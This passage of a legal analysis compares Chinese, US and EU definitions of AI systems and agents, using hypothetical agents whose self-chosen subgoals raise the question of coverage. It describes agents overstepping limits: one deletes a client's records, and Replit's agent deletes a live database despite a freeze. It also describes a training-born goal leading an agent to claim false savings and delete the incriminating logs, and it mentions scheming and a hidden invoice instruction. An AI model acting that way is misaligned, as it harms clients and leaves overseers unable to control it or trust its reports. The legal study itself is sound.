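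The duties fit the agent badly, though. The measures make the provider responsible for generated content as if it were the producer, which covers a defamatory article but not a deleted storage volume. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that the earlier rules concentrated on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. The model behind the deletion of the client's records would be generative AI under the 2023 measures, but the deletion would breach none of the content duties.

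The newest binding rule, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, is narrower still. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it covers services to the public in China that imitate a natural person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples. The rule does not cover customer service tools, workplace assistants, education platforms or scientific research systems, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*.

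Unlike New York's law on AI companions, the Chinese rule does not require human-defined objectives, so a companion that decides by itself what to ask a user can still fall within the rule's definition.

An agent's own aims can still cause difficulty under such a rule. Suppose a company sells an assistant for managing work calendars, and an employee going through a divorce starts talking to it every night. The assistant, trained to keep users satisfied, adopts the aim of keeping the employee company and starts acting like a friend. The seller would argue that it offered a calendar, but a regulator could answer that the service it provided had become a companion. The dispute would be about what the company provided, and nobody would have to find out who set the assistant's objectives.

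The wording does not settle such a case. Jia and Long thought the term "emotional interaction" in the December 2025 draft might need clarification. The final text added that the interaction must be continuous, which excludes a single kind remark but not remarks made every night. In the law journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) also find the definitions inadequate and propose a general definition followed by a list of examples. They think the measures leave the position of the regulated party unclear, and would give direct and indirect providers different duties, a distinction similar to the court's in the AlienChat case.

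### The terminology standard and the objectives it requires

China's national terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions 针对人类定义的给定目标, "for given objectives defined by humans". This definition closely follows ISO/IEC 22989, published the same year. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies need not follow unless a law, a contract or a regulator's notice refers to it.

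Europe also has a standard that includes the human-defined clause and a law that omits it. The mismatch matters less in China because the binding rules contain no general definition of AI that could conflict with the standard. To decide whether the 2023 measures apply, a regulator has to ask whether a model can generate content, and the standard does not help answer that.

Most Chinese definitions of agents have not copied the clause. CAICT's *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report by a government research institute, describes an agent as something that perceives its surroundings and uses tools to act toward "specific goals". This is close to the definition in Russell and Norvig's textbook, and it does not specify who chose the goals. Industry associations have also issued voluntary standards, such as the China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), on the security of agents'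 behavior.

### City regulations and scholars' drafts

Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed regulations in 2022 to promote their AI industries. Shenzhen defines AI as the use of computers, or devices they control, to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence by perceiving an environment, acquiring knowledge and reasoning. Like Indiana's definition, this one is based on resemblance to people. Shanghai's definition is similar but adds that the system uses its knowledge to obtain the best results, without specifying who decides which results are best. Both definitions would cover the cost-cutting agent. Because the regulations are largely meant to help the industry grow, the definitions mainly affect who can get public support.

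In 2026, four Beijing municipal departments issued ten measures that support agent development and commit the city to exploring tiered and classified supervision of agents, as Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) reports. The measures do not yet set up the tiers.

Chinese legal scholars have drafted a general AI law more than once, but none of the drafts has been enacted. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its Model AI Law in 2023 and has revised it since. The first version defined AI as automated systems that operate with a degree of autonomy, serve particular objectives and can influence a physical or virtual environment through predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition kept the OECD's reference to objectives but left out the condition that humans define them. Another group of scholars published its own proposal in March 2024. Both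 proposals predate the wide use of agents.

### The government's policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Opinions define agents (智能体) as "intelligent systems" capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, gives the Chinese alongside an English translation. Opinions of this kind set policy and direct officials' work, so companies do not face fines under them for noncompliance.

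This definition comes closer to describing the firm's agent than any of the binding rules do, because it includes execution. Deleting a volume is execution, whether or not it is also content or a decision. Unlike the clause on human-defined objectives, the Chinese definition does not mention objectives, so a system meets it based on what it can do, regardless of where its aims came from.

The firm's storage sub-agent might start each job with no record of earlier ones. On a strict reading, it would then lack memory, one of the five abilities. But other parts of the opinions deal with groups of cooperating agents, so the ministries probably did not mean to exclude such sub-agents.

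The Cyberspace Administration of China explained its concern about agents in *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), which links their high autonomy and high permissions to privacy leaks, actions beyond their authority and loss of control over their behavior. Adoption among Chinese companies rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to survey figures in Zhou, Wang and Li's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026). At a ZTE factory in Nanjing, an agent moves materials for the next day's orders closer to hand on quiet nights, which has cut the monthly picking distance from more than 400,000 meters to 160,000.

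In point 6 of the opinions, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the government calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and an agent must not exceed what the user authorized.

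The opinions do not list which actions belong in which group, so it is unclear how they apply to the firm's case. Canceling a duplicate subscription could belong in the third group. Deleting a storage volume probably belongs in the first or second, and Geopolitechs lists file deletion among the questions that product makers will now have to settle. Ranking employees is the hardest to place, because the manager's approval of a 20% cut might cover every step that serves the cut or only the steps a reasonable manager would expect.

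Under this approach, the test is whether a person allowed a subgoal, rather than whether a person set it. This test suits agents better because it still applies when the agent made up the subgoal. It also separates the two cases that are hard to tell apart under the OECD's account. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice acts outside the manager's authorization, even though its action can still be traced back to the people who built the agent.

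The right to the final say is of little use once an action can't be undone. The manager learned of the deletion on Friday, if at all, after the records were gone. To make the right effective, a builder would have to make the agent stop before irreversible steps or keep a copy of deleted records for some days. The opinions call for embedded rules, behavioral guardrails and tools that detect, block and recover from improper actions, but they leave the design to later standards.

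How strictly the government will supervise an agent depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. For daily entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The vaccine warehouse would plausibly be in the stricter group. The cost-cutting agent does office work and would be in the lighter group, although it destroyed a client's records.

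### Responsibility for what the agent does

The opinions give no formula for dividing losses among the model developer, the agent builder and the user. They ask development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers to write fair user agreements that define each side's rights and responsibilities. In practice, this leaves much of the question to contracts drafted by the seller. Huxiu's commentary *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026) describes the rules on responsibility as the least mature layer of the system, behind those on identity and authorization. It also reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, treats agent risks separately and covers the planning stage, where subgoals arise.

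In June 2026 China published seven national standards, numbered GB/Z 185, on how agents connect with one another. They cover identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use (Zhou, 2026, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*). Trusted identities are meant to make cooperating agents traceable (Zhu, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*). Records that trace agents in this way could show an investigator, for example, that a main agent gave a storage sub-agent its task, but not which company should pay. Standards on auditing agents are still to come.

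Rules for phones are stricter because the government can refuse to license a device. On 6 November 2026, the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled agent. Makers must test that the agent and the device work together, assess the risk of fraud and give each agent a unique identity code, with the GB/Z standards as the reference, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). They must also keep the product consistent before and after licensing, and report major changes. The notice places responsibility on the device maker. Checks before sale and at each major change may miss a subgoal that appears only when the owner gives the agent an unusual task.

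Zhou (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the same notice encourages app developers to declare whether they consent to agents operating their apps. This lets a third party influence which steps an agent may choose. A month earlier, Ji (2026) argued in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* that the user's authorization should be the basic rule. Some Chinese courts have also required the platform's permission, but Ji reads those rulings as specific to particular unfair competition cases and considers the requirement unsuitable as a general condition for access.

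Ji also uses the agency rules in China's Civil Code to attribute an AI agent's actions to its user. Under those rules, what a representative does in the principal's name and within the authority given takes effect for the principal. Ji applies this to software by analogy, without granting it any legal status, so a window seat that an agent books on a user's account legally counts as the user's own booking. In support, Ji cites an August 2026 ruling by a US appeals court, which held that when the AI company Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon with a customer's login, the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

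The analogy works best for the steps that cause the least trouble. The Civil Code rule covers legal acts such as concluding a contract, not acts such as deleting a disk. Acts outside the representative's authority normally do not bind the principal unless the principal approves them afterward. A human representative who exceeds that authority can then be personally liable, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued. Ji concedes that a single general authorization may not match the tasks an agent later performs and that its scope may be hard to prove. He also classifies the case of an agent that is told to watch advertisements but fakes clicks on them as fraud rather than agency.

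China has an older and firmer rule that applies to the ranking of employees. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 puts its duties on the organization or individual that independently decides the purposes and means of handling personal data. The firm could argue that the agent chose both. But the agent is neither an organization nor an individual, so accepting that argument would leave nobody owing the employees these duties, and a court is much more likely to treat the firm as having decided. Official guidance is moving in the same direction. In August 2026, Hong Kong's privacy regulator published a security checklist for agents that drew on a national guide from July (PCPD, 2026). Its first step is for users to define the purposes for which an agent collects and handles personal data.

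On 4 November 2026 twenty organizations, including Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, published a voluntary pact that commits them to eight measures, including protecting users' rights and strengthening security. The signatories accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes the pact as a way to carry out the self-regulation that the May opinions call for.

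### Plans for a general law

The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The plan also called for legislation on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on key uses of AI.

A general AI law would probably need a general definition of AI, which the rules for individual services have so far done without. If its drafters used the definition in GB/T 41867-2022, binding Chinese law would refer to human-defined objectives for the first time. This would raise doubt about whether the law covers agents that set their own subgoals, which the service rules avoid. The May 2026 definition of an agent would also avoid that doubt, but it covers only one form of AI and would exclude a simple program that scores loan applications.

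## Whether an agent that sets its own subgoals is still covered

U.S. law already leaves doubt about whether an agent that sets its own subgoals is covered, and a Chinese law might import that doubt. Under section 9401(3) of the U.S. Code, a machine counts as artificial intelligence if it "can, for a given set of human-defined objectives," produce decisions or similar outputs that affect its surroundings. The firm's cost-cutting agent ranked employees and deleted a storage volume to pursue aims that no person had defined.

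The clause could decide a lawsuit. Suppose Congress passed a law that required companies to keep a recoverable copy of anything an AI system deletes, let anyone harmed by a violation sue, and used the definition of AI in section 9401(3). The firm kept no copy of the client's records, so the client sues. The firm answers that its agent is not artificial intelligence, because no person chose the aim of removing unused storage volumes.

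### Three readings of the human-defined clause

A judge could read the clause in three ways. On the starting-objective reading, a person only has to have given the system an objective when the work began. On the every-objective reading, people must have defined every objective the system pursues. On the capability reading, the system only has to be able to work toward human-defined objectives, because the definition covers a system that "can" do this, even if it is doing something else at the time.

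The phrase "a given set" favors the starting-objective reading. It suggests that the system receives its objectives before it decides anything, and then makes decisions for those objectives. On this reading, removing unused volumes would be a decision the agent made to reach the manager's target. The statute's next sentence describes AI systems that "formulate options for information or action", which also fits software that works out its own steps.

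The history of the clause also supports covering such an agent. In the commentaries by Custis and colleagues, Nathan Walker writes that the definition's emphasis on perception and modeling reflected advances such as self-driving cars and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's developers gave it the objective of winning, and it worked out for itself which parts of the board to fight over. If choosing its own subgoals meant a system was no longer AI, the definition would exclude one of the programs that Walker thinks it reflected.

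The firm would reply that this reading gives the word "human-defined" almost no effect, since nearly every system starts work because a person wanted something. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. The firm would therefore prefer the every-objective reading, on which "human-defined" describes the whole set, so that an agent that acts for the sake of even one aim of its own is not acting for a set of human-defined objectives. The firm could add that the OECD dropped the phrase in 2023 partly because some systems have objectives that nobody wrote, which suggests that the phrase did not fit those systems. If the law carried criminal penalties, the firm could also invoke the rule that courts resolve serious doubt about a penal statute in the defendant's favor.

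The OECD revised its text almost three years after section 9401(3) became law, so the revision is poor evidence of what Congress meant. If the definition required humans to set every objective, the agent would count as artificial intelligence while it canceled duplicate subscriptions but not once it decided to rank the employees. A company could then escape the law by keeping less control over its software. It is hard to see why Congress would have wanted such a rule.

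Weitzel reads the clause almost as narrowly and treats the result as a reason to abandon it. On this reading, the clause excludes rogue systems, which pursue goals that people did not give them and may not want. A regulation would then stop covering a system at the moment people lost control of it.

Section 9401(3) covers a system that "can" make decisions for human-defined objectives, whereas Weitzel describes the definition as covering AI that is "pursuing" them. The capability reading depends on the word "can". An ambulance is a vehicle that can carry patients, and it is still an ambulance when a thief uses it to move furniture. By the same reasoning, the agent was artificial intelligence when it deleted the volume, because it could take an objective from a person, as it had done on Monday.

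This reading also suits agencies that list their AI systems and companies that have to work out before a launch which laws apply, because both need an answer that doesn't change with each new line of an agent's plan. The firm's best reply is that almost any program can work toward an objective that a person sets, so the clause would again exclude very little. That is true, but the statute's second sentence, on perceiving an environment and turning those perceptions into models, would still separate AI from much ordinary software.

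The client gains from the capability reading and usually from the starting-objective reading, while the firm and the agent builder gain from the every-objective reading. These positions would reverse under a law that benefits companies using AI. If Congress capped the damages those companies owe, for example, the firm would argue that its agent was artificial intelligence, and the client would argue that no person had defined the agent's objectives. A company that wins one case on the every-objective reading could therefore lose the protection of such a law in a later case.

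### Four test cases

A court would probably reject the every-objective reading in the firm's case. The other two readings give the same result in that case but different results when the agent's link to a person is weaker. The table shows which of four kinds of agent each reading covers, with the newer wording in the last column.

| Case | Starting-objective | Every-objective | Capability | "Explicit or implicit objectives" |
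|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's agent, which the manager instructed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sub-agent that only another agent instructed | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent still running after its task has lapsed | Probably | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, with some doubt in the US |
| An agent following a goal that arose in training and that nobody intended | Yes, if a person also gave it a task | No | Yes, if it still takes instructions | Yes in the EU, less certain in the US |

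Something close to the firm's case happened in 2025. *SB 1106* (2026), in which staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyze a bill about agents, quotes *Fortune*'s report on an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, had ordered a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. On the starting-objective reading, the agent is plainly AI because Lemkin had set it to work. On the every-objective reading, its disobedience would help the defense, because the further an agent departs from its instructions, the easier it is to argue that its aims were its own.

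The storage sub-agent received its whole task from the main agent. If the firm bought both as one product, a court could treat them as a single system whose objective came from the manager. But suppose the main agent delegated the task to a sub-agent run by another company, and the client sued that company. "Human-defined" suggests that a person decided the objective, and the manager had never mentioned storage volumes. The client could argue that the manager's objective passes down with the delegated work, but the argument gets weaker with every agent in between. The capability reading avoids this problem because the sub-agent would have followed the same written instructions from a person.

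Some writers settle this point in their definitions of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes registering agents and tying them to responsible parties, includes any agent that another agent created, even a copy of itself. New Zealand's 2025 guidance for businesses, quoted in *Mind the Gap*, describes agentic AI as performing tasks "on behalf of a user or another system."

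Suppose the firm's agent reached its 20% target on Friday and nobody switched it off. The following week it kept looking for savings and deleted another volume. The firm could argue that the manager's objective ended with the deadline, so the agent was by then pursuing an objective of its own. The client could answer that the clause requires people to have defined the objective, not to still want the result. The client has the better argument, and on the capability reading the question doesn't arise. The every-objective reading would oddly exclude an agent that had found a cleverer way to save money, while possibly still covering one that merely repeated its old task.

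The goal that arose in training is the hardest case. Suppose the scoring rules rewarded reports that looked successful, and the model came to pursue looking successful for its own sake. The firm's agent then claims savings it never made and deletes the log entries that would show the claim is false. People wrote the scoring rules, but nobody defined or wanted this goal. The agent still meets the clause on the starting-objective reading, because the manager gave it a task. It also meets the clause on the capability reading, as long as it can work on tasks that people set.

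A system that ignored all instructions and pursued only a goal it had acquired in training could fall outside the definition even under the capability reading. The firm could say that the system was no longer able to decide anything for human-defined objectives, and the client would have to answer that the system had been able to when the firm bought it. Weitzel writes that advanced models "consistently scheme" when they suspect that people may get in the way of their goals. The evidence from UK AISI doesn't support a claim that strong. Its sabotage tests found no confirmed case, and in its hacking incident the agent was still trying to complete the task that people had set. Such systems may therefore be rare, but a safety law would matter most for them, so a drafter has reason to provide for them.

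### The newer wording in the same cases

The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in the EU AI Act covers all four cases with little difficulty. The sub-agent's task is an objective no matter who wrote it, and so is a task whose deadline has passed. The goal from training is implicit in the Commission's sense, because an observer could deduce it from the altered log. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that an agent satisfies every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. It adds that the legislature deliberately left "agent" undefined so that the Act would regulate systems and would not need amending whenever developers found a new way to build them.

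Weitzel disagrees that the newer wording solves the problem. In a dictionary, "implicit" means suggested without being directly expressed, and in US agency law a representative has "implied authority" to do what is necessary to carry out express instructions. On that understanding, an implicit objective is one that an explicit objective implies. Ranking employees would qualify because it served the manager's target, but a goal unrelated or hostile to what people asked for would be neither explicit nor implicit. The comparison with implied authority could also cast doubt on whether the lapsed task qualifies, because a representative's authority normally ends with the job.

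However, an objective that an agent writes into its own plan is explicit in the ordinary sense, even if no person has endorsed it. The OECD and the Commission also use "implicit" in a wider sense than Weitzel does. European courts will have the Commission's guidelines to consult, but a judge in California or Texas would have none and might well start with a dictionary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that California adapted its definition mainly from the OECD's 2023 text, so a lawyer there would have a reason to cite the OECD's explanation.

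California and New York cover a system that "can, for explicit or implicit objectives, infer" how to generate outputs, so the argument from capability also works under their laws. The EU and Texas definitions use "infers" without "can", so they depend more on how they describe the objectives, although the Texas phrase "any explicit or implicit objective" partly makes up for the missing "can".

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether setting its own subgoals takes a system outside either wording. In the handbook, Rumman Chowdhury notes that Colorado's courts had not interpreted that state's definition because the act's effective date had been delayed. The legislature has since replaced the act. The closest to an official answer is the Commission's statement, which it calls preliminary, that the AI Act's existing definitions are sufficient for agents.

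*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. Those allegations concern the company's own conduct, so the court may never have to decide what counts as AI.

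### Whether the old clause is worth keeping

Walker thinks that legal definitions fit agents badly because of the human-defined clause. In *Mind the Gap*, Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego also find the fit poor, but they object that the definitions draw regulators' attention to the wrong features.

A survey of eleven official and corporate texts found four recurring errors. Drafters describe software in terms of human reasoning and judgment. Some treat only groups of cooperating agents as agentic, although one model with tools can do as much damage. Others treat autonomy as a matter of degree, but the researchers think it begins with a change in construction, when a program runs the model in a loop and carries out its output instead of having it answer once. Finally, some texts say agents learn continuously, although most agents use a fixed model that receives stored text again. The researchers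 argue that the resulting rules are both too broad and too narrow because they miss the engineering choices that determine what an agent can do, including the system prompt, the tool permissions and the barriers between the agent and other systems.

This account bears on the lawsuit in a way Osmond and Jego do not discuss. They hold that an agent's behavior is "strictly bounded" by its developer's choices. If an agent uses more personal data than it needs, they blame missing access controls and reject the idea that the software widened its own purpose. The client could use this to argue that no subgoal is independent of people. UK AISI's hacking incident partly supports the claim. Permissions did limit the agent, which could reach a real software project only because the institute had left internet access on. But the assigned task did not limit it, since nothing in the task called for deceiving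 a volunteer.

Osmond and Jego's own definition assumes that somebody sets an agent's objectives at the start. It covers systems that plan and carry out several steps through tools, external systems and other agents. The systems must also adapt to human feedback and operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails."

This definition accurately summarizes how developers describe their products, but it would make a poor statute because it describes agents that work properly, and a safety law also has to cover those that don't. Its last condition excludes an agent that breaks its instructions. Read literally, that condition means Replit's agent would have stopped being agentic when it ignored the freeze. Weitzel makes the same objection in another form to the human-defined clause. The agent that kept running after Friday received no human feedback, so it might not qualify either.

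On the other side, Mitchell wants a definition to show that people make AI systems and set their goals. Walker partly agrees, calling the clause "ideal when emphasizing human responsibility", but still asks Congress to change it. The client would have to prove every condition in the definition, so the firm would use the clause that Mitchell values as a reminder of human responsibility to argue that it has no duties at all. A legislature that wanted the reminder could put it in a separate section, where firms could not use it against the people it was meant to protect. That section could, for example, make a deployer answerable for the subgoals of the agents it uses.

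### The possible redrafts

Drafters have also tried approaches other than Walker's proposal and the OECD's wording. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance, adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its 2023 risk framework but dropped "human-defined" from "for a given set of human-defined objectives." The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate product liability bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, refers to "human- or machine-defined objectives." Other texts leave out objectives, define a system by its effect on people, or add a separate definition of an agent.

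| Wording | The four cases | Ordinary software | Certainty in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Direct or indirect human-defined objectives" (Walker) | Firm's agent and sub-agent yes, lapsed task probably, training goal doubtful | Includes about as much as section 9401(3) | Low, because "indirect" has no limit |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" (OECD, EU, California) | All four, unless a court adopts Weitzel's meaning of "implicit" | Includes a great deal | Moderate in the EU, lower in US states |
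| "Human- or machine-defined objectives" (AI LEAD Act) | All four, with slight doubt about the training goal | Includes nearly everything | High |
| "A given set of objectives" (NIST) | All four | Includes a great deal | High |
| No mention of objectives (Indiana, UNESCO) | All four, if the system meets the other conditions | Depends on the other conditions | Often low, where the test is likeness to people |
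| Effect on people (California's inventory law, Colorado's 2026 law) | The ranking of employees, but not the deleted records | Includes little | Fairly high |
| Separate definition of an agent (California's SB 1106) | Three of the four, with the sub-agent doubtful | Includes little | Low so far |

Walker's redraft may not need the word "indirect", because it keeps "can" and so leaves the argument from capability available. Adding "indirect" could also narrow how courts read other statutes, since they often infer that a legislature amends a law in order to change it. If Congress added "direct or indirect" to section 9401(3), a defendant under any statute that kept the old words could argue that those words must have meant direct objectives only. The redraft also adds "generate" to the list of what systems do and mentions varying levels of autonomy and adaptivity. Both changes modernize the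 definition without changing what it says about who set the objectives.

The AI LEAD Act is the clearest on subgoals, and its list of outputs includes "actions", which the OECD's does not. A goal that arose in training is harder to call machine-defined, because nothing exactly defined it. The bill covers this elsewhere by counting "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design. But its definition of AI starts from "any software, data system, application, tool, or utility" and accepts any algorithmic or computational method, so a spreadsheet that recommends a budget would meet it. The American Institute of Physics' tracker entry for the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists no action since its introduction in September 2025.

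Weitzel prefers NIST's wording because it puts no qualifiers on the objectives. A defendant might argue that a "given" set of objectives must be given by someone or something, but NIST's text does not require a person to give them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California took the phrase "engineered or machine-based" from NIST's definition but took the wording on objectives from the OECD.

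None of these changes to the objectives would exclude ordinary software, because the objectives never excluded it. Weitzel argues that Minecraft meets the EU's definition because it generates the content of its world through a model, and that Microsoft Word does because it corrects phrases by itself and predicts how a sentence will end. The Commission's guidelines would exclude some simple programs through their interpretation of "infers", not through the objectives. A definition without objectives has to use other words to distinguish AI from ordinary software. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, for example, refers to a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks.

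Definitions based on effect best separate the systems a law covers from those it doesn't, but they miss much of what agents do. California's inventory of high-risk state systems covers computational processes that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, to assist or replace a person's discretionary decision, and that materially affect people. It excludes spam filters, calculators, databases and several other tools. The ranking of employees would fit if losing a software license were serious enough. The deletion of the client's records would not fit, just as it would not under Colorado's new law. The exclusion of "identity and access management tools" could also cause a dispute, because an agent that withdraws employees' licenses does work of that kind. The Canadian government's definition of an automated decision system is wider. It includes any technology that "assists or replaces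 the judgment of human decision makers", so it probably covers the deletion, but it also names rules-based systems and regression, which brings in a good deal of ordinary software.

California's SB 1106 shows how hard it is to write a separate definition of an agent. The bill, which the state senate passed 39 to 0, would only require officials to consider agents in a risk analysis and, after the Assembly committee's changes, to list them in the state's inventory. The June version covered AI only if it was "stochastic", meaning that its outputs involve an element of chance, and could break down abstract objectives, carry out actions and reach beyond its own network. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that enforcers would have to establish how random a system was, and that an agent able to break down objectives and carry out actions would not be covered if it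 could not reach beyond its own network. The group's own version required only one of these abilities, but it also required "multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would not have covered the firm's agent until that agent created a sub-agent.

The committee's staff suggested a simple definition for systems "composed of one or more agents", and the committee then chose new wording from the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon. His wording covers an AI system that can pursue "multistep or abstract goals" by dividing them into tasks or delegating them, can adjust its behavior to results without waiting for consent, and can act in the world. It doesn't depend on who set the goals, so it includes the firm's agent, the agent whose task has lapsed and the agent with a goal from training. The storage sub-agent is less certain to be covered, because it had one concrete task and perhaps nothing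 to divide. The June version would have been more likely to cover it, because that version counted what a system could do "in conjunction with" other agents. The committee's text also includes systems "operating outside its own", a phrase that is missing its noun. The California Legislature's *SB 1106* (2026), as the Assembly amended it, is dated 2 July, the day after the hearing.

Common usage of the word "agent" varies too widely to help a court much. CSIS found that IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consulting firm McKinsey seems to regard a customer service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. Official guidance also varies. *Mind the Gap* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. The government of New South Wales in Australia describes agents as adapting continuously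 through learning, though most current agents do not continuously learn in the engineering sense.

The California committee's staff think such general terms should be simple and broad at first, because later laws can narrow a broad term more easily than they can widen a narrow one. Their evidence is that the state's definition of AI had spread to 13 sections of its codes within eighteen months. Weitzel would make the breadth of a definition depend on the law's subject. A law on autonomous weapons should risk including too much, because missing a dangerous system could do so much harm, while a law on telemarketing can miss a few systems. On that approach, a law meant to prevent disasters should use NIST's wording or leave objectives out of its definition, and then limit its duties to dangerous uses. A law about hiring or lending can define systems by their effect on people.

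A separate definition of an agent does not remove the need to choose, because it usually builds on a definition of AI. The committee's version begins with "an artificial intelligence system", and California's definition of AI uses the newer wording on objectives. If Congress defined an agent as an AI system with extra abilities and left section 9401(3) alone, the firm could still argue that software setting its own subgoals was not AI, and therefore not an agent.

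## Intended purpose and the classification of agents as high-risk

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers an agent no matter who chose its subgoals. But the Act's main requirements, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose. So although the EU left the words "human-defined" out of its definition, a goal that people set still usually determines how much of the Act applies.

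The firm's cost-cutting agent is hard to classify. Its builder sold it as a tool for saving money, and the manager asked it for savings, but it began to evaluate employees, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

### Internal objectives and external purpose

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is the provider's instructions for use, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. Most of these documents exist before a customer enters any input.

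In its 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its objectives, which are internal and concern the tasks it performs and their results. The intended purpose is "externally oriented" and covers the setting for which the provider designed the system and how people must operate it. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant is intended to help one department with certain tasks. It does this partly by reaching its internal objectives and partly through external factors, such as the instructions for use and the workflow around it.

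The agent's intended purpose, to reduce the firm's spending on software and storage, therefore did not change when it added the ranking. This stability helps a company that must know before launch which rules apply.

Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The ranking fits this definition awkwardly, because the manager behaved normally and, if a single agent did all the work, no other system was involved. Calling the ranking misuse would not make the agent high-risk, because misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The concept matters mainly for systems that are already high-risk, whose providers have to plan for such misuse.

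### The steps of classification

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for public comment on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission would adopt a final version by the end of the year. Like the Commission's other guidelines, these will not be binding. The draft describes two routes by which an AI system becomes high-risk.

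Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU product laws and needs an assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this route when it amended the AI Act in July. Systems that serve only purposes such as performance optimization or convenience no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

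The provider of the vaccine warehouse's cooling agent may have intended it only to save electricity, but the agent might still count as a safety component because a malfunction could spoil medicine. Even then, it would be high-risk only if the cooling equipment fell under a listed product law and needed an outside assessment.

The firm's agent is not part of any such product, so only the second route, in Article 6(2), could make it high-risk. That route covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it. Point 4(b), on employment, includes systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work.

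The European Commission treats "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, so doing either is enough, even if the system does not affect anyone's pay or hours. Performance includes the number of tasks completed and the speed of output. The agent therefore falls under the listed use when it counts each person's documents, messages and code changes, although the same ranking would probably not trigger any duties in Colorado.

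The Commission describes the listed use as *systematic* monitoring or evaluation. The agent ranked people only once, so its builder could object that the ranking was not systematic. But the agent applied the same measure to every employee, which is systematic in another ordinary sense.

A second objection is that the agent ranked employees only as a means of saving money. The Commission's examples mostly weigh against this. A system that assigns shifts in a shop and ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and how often they accept offered shifts is high-risk, even though the ranking is only a means of filling the schedule. A courier company's system that tracks parcels and reports labeling errors only to the employee in charge is not high-risk, because any monitoring of staff is incidental. A tool that suggests cheap flights and hotels for business trips is not high-risk either. The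 builder would compare its product to the travel tool, and the employees would compare the agent's behavior to the shift system. But the shift system's provider built the ranking in, whereas the agent chose to rank employees itself.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that matches a listed use but has little influence on decisions. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
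- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
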